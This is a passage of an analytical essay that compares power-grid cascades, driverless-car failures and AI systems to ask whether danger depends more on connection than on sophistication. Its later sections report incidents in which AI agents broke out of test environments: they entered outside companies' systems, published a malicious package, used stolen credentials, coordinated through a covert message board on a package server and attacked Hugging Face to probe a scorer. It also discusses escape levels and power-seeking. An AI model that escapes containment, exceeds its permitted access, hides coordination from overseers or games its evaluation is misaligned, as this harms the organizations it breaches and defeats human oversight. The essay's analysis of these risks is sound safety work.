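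Each rule was reasonable on its own. Reconnecting a line quickly restores service after most faults, and a data center whose batteries last only a short time has good reason to start its generators when dips keep coming. The problem was the rules' combined effect across many data centers. A counter that acted on the fourth dip in a minute would also have disconnected them, 21 seconds after the first dip, but one that acted on the fifth would not have, because no minute contained five dips. The usual counter would not have acted either if the line's controls had spaced out their reconnection attempts so that no minute contained three dips.

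This was mainly a common-cause failure, because the data centers responded to the same dips with similar rules and would have disconnected even if their neighbors had stayed on. The grid had enough margin to absorb the loss. Frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 cycles per second, and voltage reached 7 percent above normal before operators lowered it by switching off capacitors, which raise voltage by supplying reactive power. The counters had much less margin, since they allowed only two dips and could not reconnect the data centers automatically.

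A larger event on July 22, 2026, also cascaded. A mechanical failure took another 230 kV line in Northern Virginia out of service, and data centers using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The sudden loss of demand raised the voltage, which led data centers using another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and a large surrounding region, puts the total at about 3,800 MW, somewhat less than the sum of the two waves. It restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, with no significant effects on reliability. As in Spain, protection against high voltage disconnected equipment and so raised the voltage further, but here the cascade stopped after the second wave.

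NERC at first responded to the 2024 event only with advice. It recommended that grid companies obtain models of how large customers respond to disturbances, study how much demand a fault might remove, and consider data centers when they program lines to reconnect. It also asked them to limit how fast large customers return to the grid, since 1,500 MW of demand reappearing at once would cause another disturbance. NERC's *Incident Review* (2026) raises the same concern about cryptocurrency mines, which also reduce their demand when the voltage dips.

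At the time of the 2026 event, NERC's mandatory standards still did not cover data centers. Six days earlier, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable rules by December 31, 2026. PJM expects that rules requiring data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances will follow in 2027.

### The United States and Canada, August 14, 2003

The blackout of August 14, 2003, developed slowly enough for people to intervene, but the operators best placed to do so did not know anything was wrong. It affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of load, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003).

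The trouble centered on FirstEnergy, a power company in northern Ohio. At about 2:14 p.m., the program that alerted its control room to problems on the grid stopped working. Nothing on the screens showed the failure, so the operators assumed from the lack of alarms that the grid was fine. The server running the program failed at 2:41. A backup server took over, but the stalled program was transferred to it, and it failed 13 minutes later. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), nobody in the control room understood for more than an hour that the computer systems were not working properly.

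The alarm program could not open or close any power lines, and its failure did harm only because the operators relied on it. Unlike the false warning of June 1980, which prompted people to check other data, the missing alarm gave the operators no reason to check anything.

Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three of the region's 345 kV lines sagged into trees that had grown too tall. Power lines sag as they heat up, but none of these was overloaded, and the first was carrying 44 percent of its rated limit. Each contact caused a short circuit, and the relays correctly tripped the lines. The power then shifted to other lines, including smaller ones that soon began to fail as well.

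The critical trip came at 4:05:57, when a relay disconnected the 345 kV line between Sammis and Star, although the line had no short circuit. This type of relay divides voltage by current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low result normally indicates a fault. But a heavily loaded line can also give a low result when the grid's voltage sags.

For example, suppose a relay trips when a line's voltage divided by its current falls below 100 ohms. At 200,000 volts and 1,000 amperes, the result is 200 ohms. If a short circuit changes these values to 100,000 volts and 5,000 amperes, the result is 20 ohms and the relay trips, as it should. If the line is merely overloaded, at 180,000 volts and 1,900 amperes, the result is about 95 ohms and the relay also trips, disconnecting a line that is still delivering power when that power is most needed.

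Engineers had given some relays a long reach so that these relays could also clear distant faults if the nearest relay failed. A longer reach means a higher limit in ohms, which makes a needless trip under heavy load more likely. Relays set this way disconnected more lines in Ohio and Michigan, and within about seven minutes of the Sammis–Star trip, the cascade had blacked out most of the affected area.

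The Task Force estimated that cutting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star trip might have prevented the wider blackout. That is about 2 percent of the load eventually lost, and about as much demand as the Virginia data centers removed by accident in 2024. A sudden drop in demand is a nuisance when voltage is normal and harmful when it is too high, but it could have helped in Ohio, where voltage was too low.

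The operators had the authority to cut demand, but without alarms they saw no need to, and no automatic system did so. The Task Force also blamed poor tree trimming and a shortage of reactive power in the area, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004). Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

### The trips nobody investigates

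The blackouts of 2003 and 2025 show that simple protection can help spread a failure across a region. They do not show how often this happens, because large failures get official investigations, while harmless trips usually get at most a brief entry in a company's log.

European rules rank grid incidents on a scale whose highest level is 3, and only incidents at levels 2 and 3 go to an expert panel for investigation. An extract from the panel's report in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) shows that little of what preceded the collapse would have qualified. The swings met none of the scale's criteria. Spain's voltage was more than 10 percent above normal for 16 seconds, but a voltage violation had to last more than 30 seconds to count. The Granada transformer trip ranked at level 0. If the plants near Badajoz had stayed connected, the panel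 would probably not have been convened or produced its 472-page report.

Shortly after 10:30 the same morning, the voltage in part of Spain's 400 kV grid had come close to 435 kV and then fallen without a blackout. Someone who studied only the events of 12:33 would overestimate how dangerous that voltage was by itself.

Blackouts are also very rare compared with trips. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) cites an average of one or two major power outages a year worldwide. The company in Dobson's records had 780 automatic outages a year. Even if those were the only automatic outages in the world, at most about one in 400 would lead to a major blackout. The true share must be far smaller, because other grids have automatic outages too.

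Perrow's complaint about accident investigators also applies to the faulty settings found in Spain. If 30 percent of plants everywhere had limits that were too low, a region that had never had a blackout would have the same share. To learn how much the settings raise the risk, investigators would need to compare plants with good and bad settings during the same voltage rises, including those that ended harmlessly.

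The panel's simulations avoid part of this problem by comparing the same event with and without a change, such as a larger reserve of reactive power. They still depend on an accurate model of the grid, and investigators had trouble getting good data from several Spanish companies.

The Virginia events are useful because NERC and PJM investigated them even though they did little damage. Data centers there disconnected about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid in July 2024, about the same in February 2025, and about 3,800 MW in July 2026. A likely reason for the increase is that the industry has grown, connecting more demand to the same kind of automatic switch. But these are only three events, and the faults differed. In 2026, a single fault started the transfer, so the dip counters may not have played the same role.

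Protection also prevents damage, so removing it would make matters worse. Without it, the short circuit in Virginia would have kept drawing a huge current instead of stopping within 66 milliseconds each time, and the lines that touched trees in Ohio could have burned or fallen. Generators and transformers that disconnect in time can restart when the grid returns. Spain probably could not have recovered in about 16 hours if high voltage had destroyed much of its equipment.

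The remedies therefore change the rules instead of abolishing them. Longer delays and higher limits would keep more plants connected through a brief rise in voltage, but they would also put more stress on equipment, so how far the settings can safely be relaxed depends on what the equipment can withstand. The European panel recommends that grid operators check protection settings directly and investigate every unexpected generator trip during normal operation. Checking only the plants that trip would miss badly set relays that have not yet been exposed to high voltage. Investigating harmless trips would also begin to provide the comparison cases that blackout studies lack.

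## What greater sophistication changes

The relays that spread blackouts follow fixed rules, so engineers can list in advance how they might fail. A relay might trip when it shouldn't, or not trip when it should. A more sophisticated controller in the same place might make these mistakes less often, but it could also fail in ways nobody had listed, or affect equipment nobody had connected it to.

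The three parts of sophistication, capability, generality and autonomy, can vary separately. Capability is how well a controller does a task. Generality is how many different tasks it can do. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, call an AI model general-purpose if it can perform a broad range of distinct tasks, even within one field such as biology. Autonomy is how far a system chooses its own steps toward a goal without human direction. A chess program is very capable but not general. A chatbot that only answers questions is general but has little autonomy. The same model gains autonomy if its developer lets it run programs and decide what to do next.

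In a conceptual analysis, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that the danger from an AI acting alone depends on a combination of properties, including its capability, autonomy and access to outside systems, and not on capability alone. These properties affect one another, because a capable and autonomous system may be able to obtain access that nobody gave it. People can also do severe harm with an AI that has little autonomy.

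### How often a controller fails

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has compared its crash record with that of human drivers. Its software has roughly the same control over one car as a human driver, and it drives on the same streets. The comparison therefore comes close to a test of changing the device while keeping its connections the same.

In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues published results for 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They counted Waymo's crashes from reports the company must file with the federal road safety regulator. They used police crash records from the same areas to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar roads. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than that estimate, 82 percent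 fewer that injured cyclists, and 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. They had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

Waymo employees wrote this study. Outsiders can check the crash reports, because the regulator publishes them, but the mileage comes from the company. An earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead of crash reports. Over 25.3 million miles, it found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries than human drivers would have had. Waymo employees helped write that study too, and the Waymo totals were only nine property claims and two injury claims.

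Neither study covers enough miles to compare deaths. US drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so less than one would be expected in 56.7 million. The human driver is also not a simple controller, since something as basic as a thermostat could not keep a car on the road. The results are good evidence that a controller's competence can change expected harm by a large factor when its authority stays the same, but they do not show a general relationship between sophistication and safety.

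On December 20, 2025, many of Waymo's cars in San Francisco failed at the same time. A substation fire had cut power to about 130,000 customers there, and traffic lights across much of the city went dark. Some of the cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. The precaution was sensible when one signal was out, but it worked badly in this common-cause failure, in which a single outage led many cars with the same software to send requests to the same group of employees.

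Human drivers also make mistakes at dark signals, but they don't all make the same one. Suppose that in every power cut, each of 1,000 human drivers has a 1 percent chance of freezing at an intersection. About ten will usually freeze, and more than 25 almost never will. Suppose also that 1,000 driverless cars share a program that works perfectly in 199 power cuts out of 200 and stops every car in the remaining one. The driverless fleet averages five frozen cars per power cut, half as many as the human drivers, but all 1,000 can freeze at once.

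A comparison of crashes would not count this kind of failure, because a stalled car that nobody hits has not crashed. The shared software also makes repairs faster. Waymo said it would update the whole fleet to account for regional power cuts, whereas nobody can retrain every human driver in a week. But a faulty update could spread in the same way, as CrowdStrike's did. A hostile person who controlled the updates would control all the cars, so the worst-case damage is much greater than for any one car.

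### How the failures look

Some failures can happen only when a controller is able to learn. Williams and Yampolskiy describe one called bursting, which appeared as engineers adopted more complex computer controls in the 1970s and 1980s. An ordinary thermostat always follows the same rule, whereas an adaptive controller keeps a mathematical model of its equipment and corrects the model whenever the predictions are wrong. The controller can then adjust as the equipment wears or the load changes, but only if the signals vary enough to reveal the model's errors.

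Suppose that a machine's output is *y* = 2*u* + 3, where *u* is the controller's command, and that the controller has to estimate the 2 and the 3. Bursting can then happen in this way:

1. The machine runs steadily with *u* at 1, so the output is always 5. Any two numbers that add up to 5 fit the data perfectly.
2. Small measurement errors slowly move the estimates, for example to −1 and 6. The predictions are still right, so nothing corrects the drift.
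3. Something lowers the output slightly. According to the faulty model, reducing *u* will raise it, so the controller reduces *u*. The output falls further, and the machine begins to swing.
4. The swings produce many different values of *u*, which finally allow the controller to estimate the numbers correctly. The machine becomes stable again.

An operator would see a machine that had run well for months suddenly shake and then recover, with no broken part to explain it. Williams and Yampolskiy say that designers could not have predicted this, because it happened only when the controller was running real equipment. They conclude that greater complexity tends to increase risk, but the example supports only the narrower claim that adaptation adds a type of failure that a fixed controller can't have. A fixed controller may still fail more often, because its settings can become wrong as the machine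 ages.

Programs that learn from examples can also fail on inputs that look ordinary to people. Changing a single pixel can make some image classifiers misidentify a picture, partly because they rely on patterns that people can't see. In one experiment that Williams and Yampolskiy cite, researchers searched for disturbances that would defeat a trained program. They found failures that random disturbances would have been extremely unlikely to reveal. A good record in ordinary tests is therefore weak evidence of how a program will handle rare inputs, and an attacker can search for those inputs.

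Better automation can make the remaining failures harder to handle, because operators pay less attention to a system that rarely needs them and get out of practice. A driver who has let the car steer for a year may have to take over when driving is most difficult. Software that explains a failure can help, and Williams and Yampolskiy describe a simulated household robot whose explanations were right about 90 percent of the time. But a wrong explanation can delay the repair more than no explanation would, as the conflicting gauges did at Three Mile Island.

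Several writers have used Perrow's theory to argue that AI will cause normal accidents. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued in 2018 that even narrow AI is prone to them, because it is often opaque, tightly coupled to other systems, and used in complex or competitive settings. Its errors could cascade before anyone noticed them. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy expect that as AI spreads, different algorithms will interact directly and form tightly coupled systems whose capacity for harm nobody can predict. They think a normal accident is inevitable.

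Opacity makes Perrow's complex interaction more likely, since operators can't anticipate the behavior of systems they don't understand. But complex interaction doesn't require opacity. The AWS address programs were simple and their owner could read every line, yet they interacted in a way nobody had foreseen. Algorithms that interact directly are also not always tightly coupled, any more than people who exchange email are. The claim that an accident is only a matter of time has the same weakness as Perrow's "inevitable", because neither gives a rate.

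### Autonomy, escape and the assumptions of 2021

Reach differs from the other two effects because it changes what a failure can affect. Williams and Yampolskiy have four levels each for autonomy and for escape potential, which is an AI's potential to get past the barriers that keep it in its assigned environment:

| Level | Autonomy | Escape potential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or none, like an if-then rule | None, like conventional software |
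| 1 | Limited and well-understood optimization, like an image classifier | May achieve its goal in unexpected and unwanted ways |
| 2 | Has goals and interacts repeatedly with its surroundings, like a game-playing program | Intentionally tries to hack its environment |
| 3 | Acts independently on its own motivation, like a person | Has the ability and drive to break through most security |

Relays, thermostats and MCAS would score 0 on both scales. At level 2, Williams and Yampolskiy recommend ordinary cybersecurity, as if the AI were a weak human opponent. If a system may reach level 3, they recommend an air gap, which physically separates it from other networks. They thought only a future AI with general, humanlike intelligence would reach level 3, though they warned that such an AI might arrive sooner than people expected.

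Several of their assumptions are now out of date. In 2021, they wrote that AI systems either did not try to escape or could not, and that none could establish a lasting presence on other computers. They expected the differences between simulations and the real world to help prevent narrow AI from affecting the real world. They also thought that most research AI needed no complex safety measures, because it controlled nothing important and only scientists saw its outputs. In 2026, AI agents that companies were testing entered the computers of several outside organizations.

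### Connections left open by mistake

In July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model might have been able to reach the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, models broke into the real systems of three organizations. In the tests, a model had to break into a simulated company and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic intended to connect the models only to the simulation and told them they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm that supplied the tests left the internet connection open.

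| Model | What it reached | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company with the same name as the fictional target, including credentials and a database with several hundred rows of production data | Recognized in every run that the system was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | A public software registry, where it published a malicious package that ran on 15 systems. It then used a security company's stolen credentials to enter more of that company's systems | Considered that the internet might be real, then wrongly concluded that it was simulated |
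| Internal research model (one run) | One company's online application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But two of the three incidents began when the model had trouble reaching its simulated target, so a faulty test may be much more likely to lead to a break-in than one that works.

Closing the internet connection would probably have prevented all three incidents without any change to the models. Anthropic says checking every connection before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The incidents resemble the ground stop of November 2026, when officials also misjudged what a routine job could affect. But the connection was dangerous because the models, unlike a thermostat, could use it, even though they needed only basic techniques. Mythos 5 also went beyond the connection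 it had by registering the email address and account it needed to publish its package.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models to act as people intend. It has an interest in that view, and it was discussing an outside review with METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Only the newest of the three models stopped by itself. If that pattern held, greater capability would reduce one kind of harm, because a system has to recognize that a target is real before it can decide to leave it alone. Anthropic warns that three incidents in different tests are too few to establish the pattern.

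Sometimes the victim leaves the connection open. In October 2026, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, said AI developers had told it about models that entered the live systems of Indian organizations during research and testing. The models read business records, including personal data. According to the advisory, quoted in The Indian Express' *Bypassing firewalls, AI agents accessed data of Indian firms*, they used credentials and settings exposed in public code and elsewhere. An unnamed official told the same newspaper that the models belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic and that the damage was relatively limited. According to The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*, one agent was working with data from an American company when it reached the systems of an Indian firm that did back-office work for that company. The business relationship had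 created a path between the two firms that probably nobody had considered when working out what the agent could affect.

### Connections the agents made for themselves

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. The agent was supposed to have internet access, and the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal was open to the public. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got around the block. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had accessed patient records. The agent also wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable*.

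Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact of the breach "relatively minor". The portal held mostly aggregate data and was separate from the main Medicare system, so there was little for the agent to damage. Nobody in the government noticed the breach. OpenAI discovered it on August 11 and reported it on September 10, 84 days after it happened. An agent with access to a more important system could have kept that access for a long time.

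The largest incident began with much tighter restrictions. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. OpenAI (2026) says the test environment gave the agents no direct internet access. They could use the network only to install software packages from a server inside the company, and they were supposed to work separately.

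Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the agents used this package server as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The server had its own internet connection for downloading software, and the agents exploited flaws in the server to reach the internet.

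According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. They also took over part of an application on another cloud service and used it as a base for later attacks. By July 19, they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI also found that they had used four accounts on four other services.

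The reported harm was much smaller than this access would have allowed. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data, and some copied private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. Both companies had to investigate and secure their systems, and OpenAI delayed some training runs. The agents were looking for ways to pass a test, but a hostile person with the same access could have looked for things to destroy or sell.

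OpenAI had already tried to close the connection once. In May, agents in earlier training runs had begun leaving messages and reaching the internet through the package server. After heavy agent activity made the server fail on July 4, OpenAI's security staff removed exposed credentials, blocked a known route and rebuilt the server. On July 8, the agents found another way to the internet and set up a new message board. By contrast, blocking two sites was enough to steady the FAA's network, because the routers could not look for another route.

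When a developer leaves a connection open by mistake, the system's actual connections still determine what it can affect, and the remedy is to check them. But if a system can make its own connections, even a correct list of the links it was given will understate the worst-case damage, so an analyst also has to ask what the system could obtain through each link. OpenAI's agents needed only one permitted link, to a server with other links of its own. They could not have taken that route if the server had been stocked with packages in advance and cut off from the internet. Because even these agents needed an existing path, it is debatable whether sophistication matters more than connections.

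The incident fits Perrow's theory in some ways. The package server was a shared component that took on an unplanned second function, and agents that were supposed to be separate began to affect one another through it. Each could build on what the others had learned, so the group achieved things that Wijk and colleagues think even long-running agents could not have done alone. But there was plenty of warning, so it was not a pure system accident. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team had seen agents posting messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who responded to the server's failure in July did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

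The agents also don't fit neatly into the levels of Williams and Yampolskiy. They broke through several layers of security, which puts them near level 3 for escape. Yet they were working on the tests they had been given and showed no clear sign of the independent motivation that defines level 3 for autonomy. A system can therefore escape without a humanlike wish for freedom. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and almost all the tasks discussed on the message board were among these. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas OpenAI had first said that the agents wanted the answers. The agents assumed that the scorer would check how they had found each answer. According to OpenAI, it did not, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

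Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but the three of them spent a total of only six days at the company. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They did not check OpenAI's separate account.

Unlike large blackouts, most of these incidents came to light only because developers searched their own records. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the break-ins, nor had any of the Indian organizations. Because they were found this way, the incidents are less biased toward severe harm than a list of disasters would be, but the public record depends on what companies look for and choose to disclose. Earlier in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, and Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after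 Reuters published the story. METR has documented dozens more incidents at the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. These cases show that some AI agents have reach, but estimating how often they use it would require the number of comparable runs that ended normally.

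## Does danger depend more on connection than on sophistication?

The argument that connections matter more has four steps:

1. A system does harm only through its effects on other things.
2. What the system is connected to limits those effects.
3. Connections differ in the harm they allow by far more than controllers differ in how often they fail.
4. Danger therefore depends more on connection than on sophistication.

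The conclusion also needs two assumptions that the list leaves out. It assumes that a controller has only the connections that people gave it, and that people don't choose those connections according to how well it works. Both assumptions are reasonable for a bathroom thermostat. Much of the disagreement about advanced AI is over whether they hold for systems that can plan, or that work so well that people keep giving them more to do.

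### Harm needs an effect

The claim that a system harms only through its effects is close to true by definition. The best chess program in the world, running on a computer with no network, screen or printer, has little effect on its surroundings beyond the heat the computer gives off. The computer's battery could catch fire, but that risk doesn't depend on how well the program plays chess.

A system that sends nothing can still do harm through its connection to people. When an alarm program stalled in Ohio in 2003, its operators took the silence as a sign that all was well. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise include advice in the safety assessment. A model that only produces text has fewer direct means of action than one connected to tools, but a user may follow a wrong recommendation.

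This reply preserves the claim by counting readers and operators as connections. But almost every useful system has such connections, and unplugging its cables does not remove them.

The view that danger depends on sophistication can also be made true by definition. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone pointed out that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, and Patel concluded that he had really defined power. Similarly, if sophistication means the ability to get things done in the world, no evidence could show that more of it doesn't bring more power. Whether it does is a question of fact if sophistication instead means capability, generality and autonomy.

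### From intelligence to power

The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised this question in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of the book *Superintelligence*. In the book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that an AI far more intelligent than people might take control of the world. Davis objected that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom's evidence is that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous physical power, but Davis answered that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. A superintelligence might have no more control over people than an elephant, with its far bigger brain, has over a mouse.

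Davis also proposed that programs with great physical power, such as those that control the power grid or nuclear weapons, should be conventional programs whose behavior people understand very well. They would need protection against sabotage by AI, but they already need protection against human saboteurs, and he thought the two problems were not very different. In 2019, he still disagreed with Bostrom about the link between intelligence and power, among other things, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*.

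In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, replied that the gap could be far wider than the one between elephants and mice. Its main example is speed. Physics allows hardware at least a million times faster than the brain, and AI scientists with only that advantage could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. Davis had written that running faster only saves time, and MIRI answered that saving time is exactly the ability that worries Bostrom.

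However, faster thinking removes only one limit. MIRI concedes that if a discovery required a new particle accelerator, the resources to build it might hold an AI back more than its speed of thought, which would make the AI easier to monitor. A heater controller that runs a million times faster still has to wait for the room to warm up. Faster thinking helps most where the connection is also fast, as on a computer network. MIRI's reply does not address Davis's proposal to leave dangerous equipment to conventional programs, which would limit the AI's connections rather than its intelligence.

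Patel argues that power comes mainly from authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to cooperate. Physicists do not run the world, and a president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate. One reader replied that an AI could run as thousands of nearly identical copies, which might achieve cooperation, one of the things authority provides, without needing anyone's trust. The copies would still need something to act on, but the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's 2026 tests showed that a single shared server can be enough to start with.

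Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also computer scientists, make the fullest case for acting on connections in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that AI's effects depend on power, not intelligence. They divide the fear of losing control into two steps. First, growing capability gives AI systems more power, and then powerful systems escape human control. Writers who expect superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to make powerful systems act in human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep capable systems from gaining that much power. Their example is nuclear reactor control, where narrow automatic tools handle the tasks that are too fast for people, while people keep overall control.

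They also doubt that a model can always determine whether its output will do harm. A program that writes a persuasive email can't detect whether the sender is advertising shoes or stealing passwords, because that depends on what the sender does with the email. Filters at the receiving end have more information to base that decision on.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* calls it "deeply wrong" to see AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs, but accepts that some of the policy advice may be right.

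### Do connections stay where people put them?

The strongest reason to doubt that danger depends more on connection than on sophistication is that some systems can reach beyond the connections they were given. The agents that got from a package server to Hugging Face had effects well beyond their permitted connections. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a reason to expect such behavior from systems that plan, because keeping options open and acquiring resources can help with a wide range of goals.

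Suppose a system can either finish with the access it has, which leads to one possible outcome, or obtain an extra account, which lets it reach any of nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the best one for the system's goal, obtaining the account is the better choice nine times out of ten, even if its goal gives the account no value in itself.

The example depends on a system that compares outcomes and picks the best, which a thermostat doesn't do. Training also doesn't produce goals at random, and a developer may succeed in making a system that respects limits. One of the three Anthropic models that reached real targets stopped when it identified where it was. The reasoning explains why reach is a natural result of planning, but it isn't enough to predict how often a particular system will use that reach.

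People can also extend a system's connections. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access. Sienicki and Sienicki add that operators may expand a system's role over time, so its initial restrictions are incomplete evidence of its later limits.

A defender of the argument can correctly reply that all of these routes still require a connection, since users can only grant access they have. But this changes the claim to say that harm is limited by everything the system could reach, which depends partly on how capable it is.

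### A heater and a reactor

Suppose a simple controller fails once in 100 years and a sophisticated one fails once in 1,000. A failure costs $1,000 if the controller runs a heater and $1 billion if it runs a reactor's cooling. Multiplying the yearly chance of failure by its cost gives the expected harm per year:

| | Simple controller | Sophisticated controller |
|---|---|---|
| Heater | $10 | $1 |
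| Reactor | $10 million | $1 million |

Moving either controller from the heater to the reactor multiplies the expected harm by a million, while replacing the simple controller with the sophisticated one divides it by ten. These figures are invented, but the tenfold difference is realistic. Waymo's researchers found reductions in injury crashes by factors of about 6 to 25.

The comparison still depends on which cases go into the table. Similarly, one can't say whether the areas of rectangles depend more on width or on height without knowing how much each varies. If the table included a controller that failed every week and one that failed once in 20,000 years, their failure rates would also differ by a factor of about a million.

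Nobody would keep a heater controller that failed every week, so the devices in use vary less than the devices that could be built. Connections in use also vary less than possible ones, since nobody attaches a household thermostat to a reactor without other safeguards. Suppose the simple controller's failure damages the reactor only if three independent safeguards also fail, and each fails one time in 100. The expected harm then falls from $10 million a year to $10, the same as for the heater.

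Among systems in use, expected harm may therefore vary much less than potential damage. The connection still matters, because it is the reason for the three safeguards. The low expected harm depends on the safeguards failing independently. If 1 percent of the controller's failures disabled all three at once, the expected harm would be at least $100,000 a year instead of $10.

### When the heater controller can reach the reactor

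The table assumes that a heater controller can affect only the heater. Now suppose that the sophisticated one has a yearly chance *r* of getting from the heater to the reactor and causing the billion-dollar failure. Its expected harm in dollars per year becomes

1 + 1,000,000,000 × *r*

The simple controller has no reach, so its expected harm is still $10. The sophisticated one is worse when *r* is greater than 9 × 10⁻⁹, or about one chance in 111 million a year.

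| Yearly chance of causing the reactor failure | Expected harm of the sophisticated heater controller |
|---|---|
| None | $1 |
| 1 in a billion | $2 |
| 1 in 111 million | $10 |
| 1 in a million | $1,001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about $1 million |

In the last row, the controller is as dangerous connected to the heater as it would be if the plant's owner had put it in charge of the reactor.

Nobody could establish by observation that *r* is below the threshold, because 95 percent confidence would require about 330 million controller-years without an incident, equivalent to a million heaters running for 330 years. Confidence has to come from the design instead. For example, a mechanical thermostat has no way to send a message, so its *r* is zero.

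We can also divide *r* into steps. Suppose the controller has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of trying to enter other systems, 1 attempt in 1,000 gets into the reactor's network, and 1 intrusion in 1,000 causes the failure. Then *r* is 1 in a billion, and the sophisticated controller is still safer, with an expected harm of $2 a year. But these chances may depend on how capable the controller is. If a controller skilled enough to get into the network can also cause the failure 1 time in 10, *r* is 1 in 10 million and the expected harm is $101 a year, ten times that of the simple controller.

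The chance of an attempt depends mainly on the controller, but the other two quantities also depend on the plant. An owner who cuts every link between the reactor's controls and outside networks lowers *r* for every heater controller in the world, whereas making one heater controller safer protects the plant only from that controller.

Simple devices can sometimes affect systems beyond their own too. An intruder might use a cheap networked thermostat with a weak password to get into a building's other systems. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, spread from computer to computer without being able to plan, because its builders had studied the target and done the planning. For a networked device, we should therefore compare the simple and sophisticated controllers' values of *r*. The sophisticated one is worse if its chance of causing the reactor failure is more than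 9 × 10⁻⁹ higher.

Some kinds of sophistication also do not increase reach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver. It describes the car's risk of escaping human control as negligible because the car could only drive. The car could still run someone over, but that danger would come from its weight and speed, and greater driving skill would reduce it.

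### Competence attracts connections

The heater and reactor example also treats the choice of controller and the choice of target as separate, but people usually give more work to whatever does it best. A building's owner might sensibly let the simple controller run one heater and put the sophisticated one in charge of all the heating, water and locks, where a failure costs $100,000. Although the sophisticated controller fails a tenth as often, its expected harm is $100 a year, compared with $10 for the simple one.

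Whether sophistication made the building more dangerous depends on what the comparison holds fixed. With the same connections, the better controller is safer. If the owner adds connections because the controller is better, it becomes more dangerous, although all of the increase comes from what it controls. According to Williams and Yampolskiy, broadening the role of AI in a system also makes the system harder for its operators to understand, so accidents may become more likely as well as more costly.

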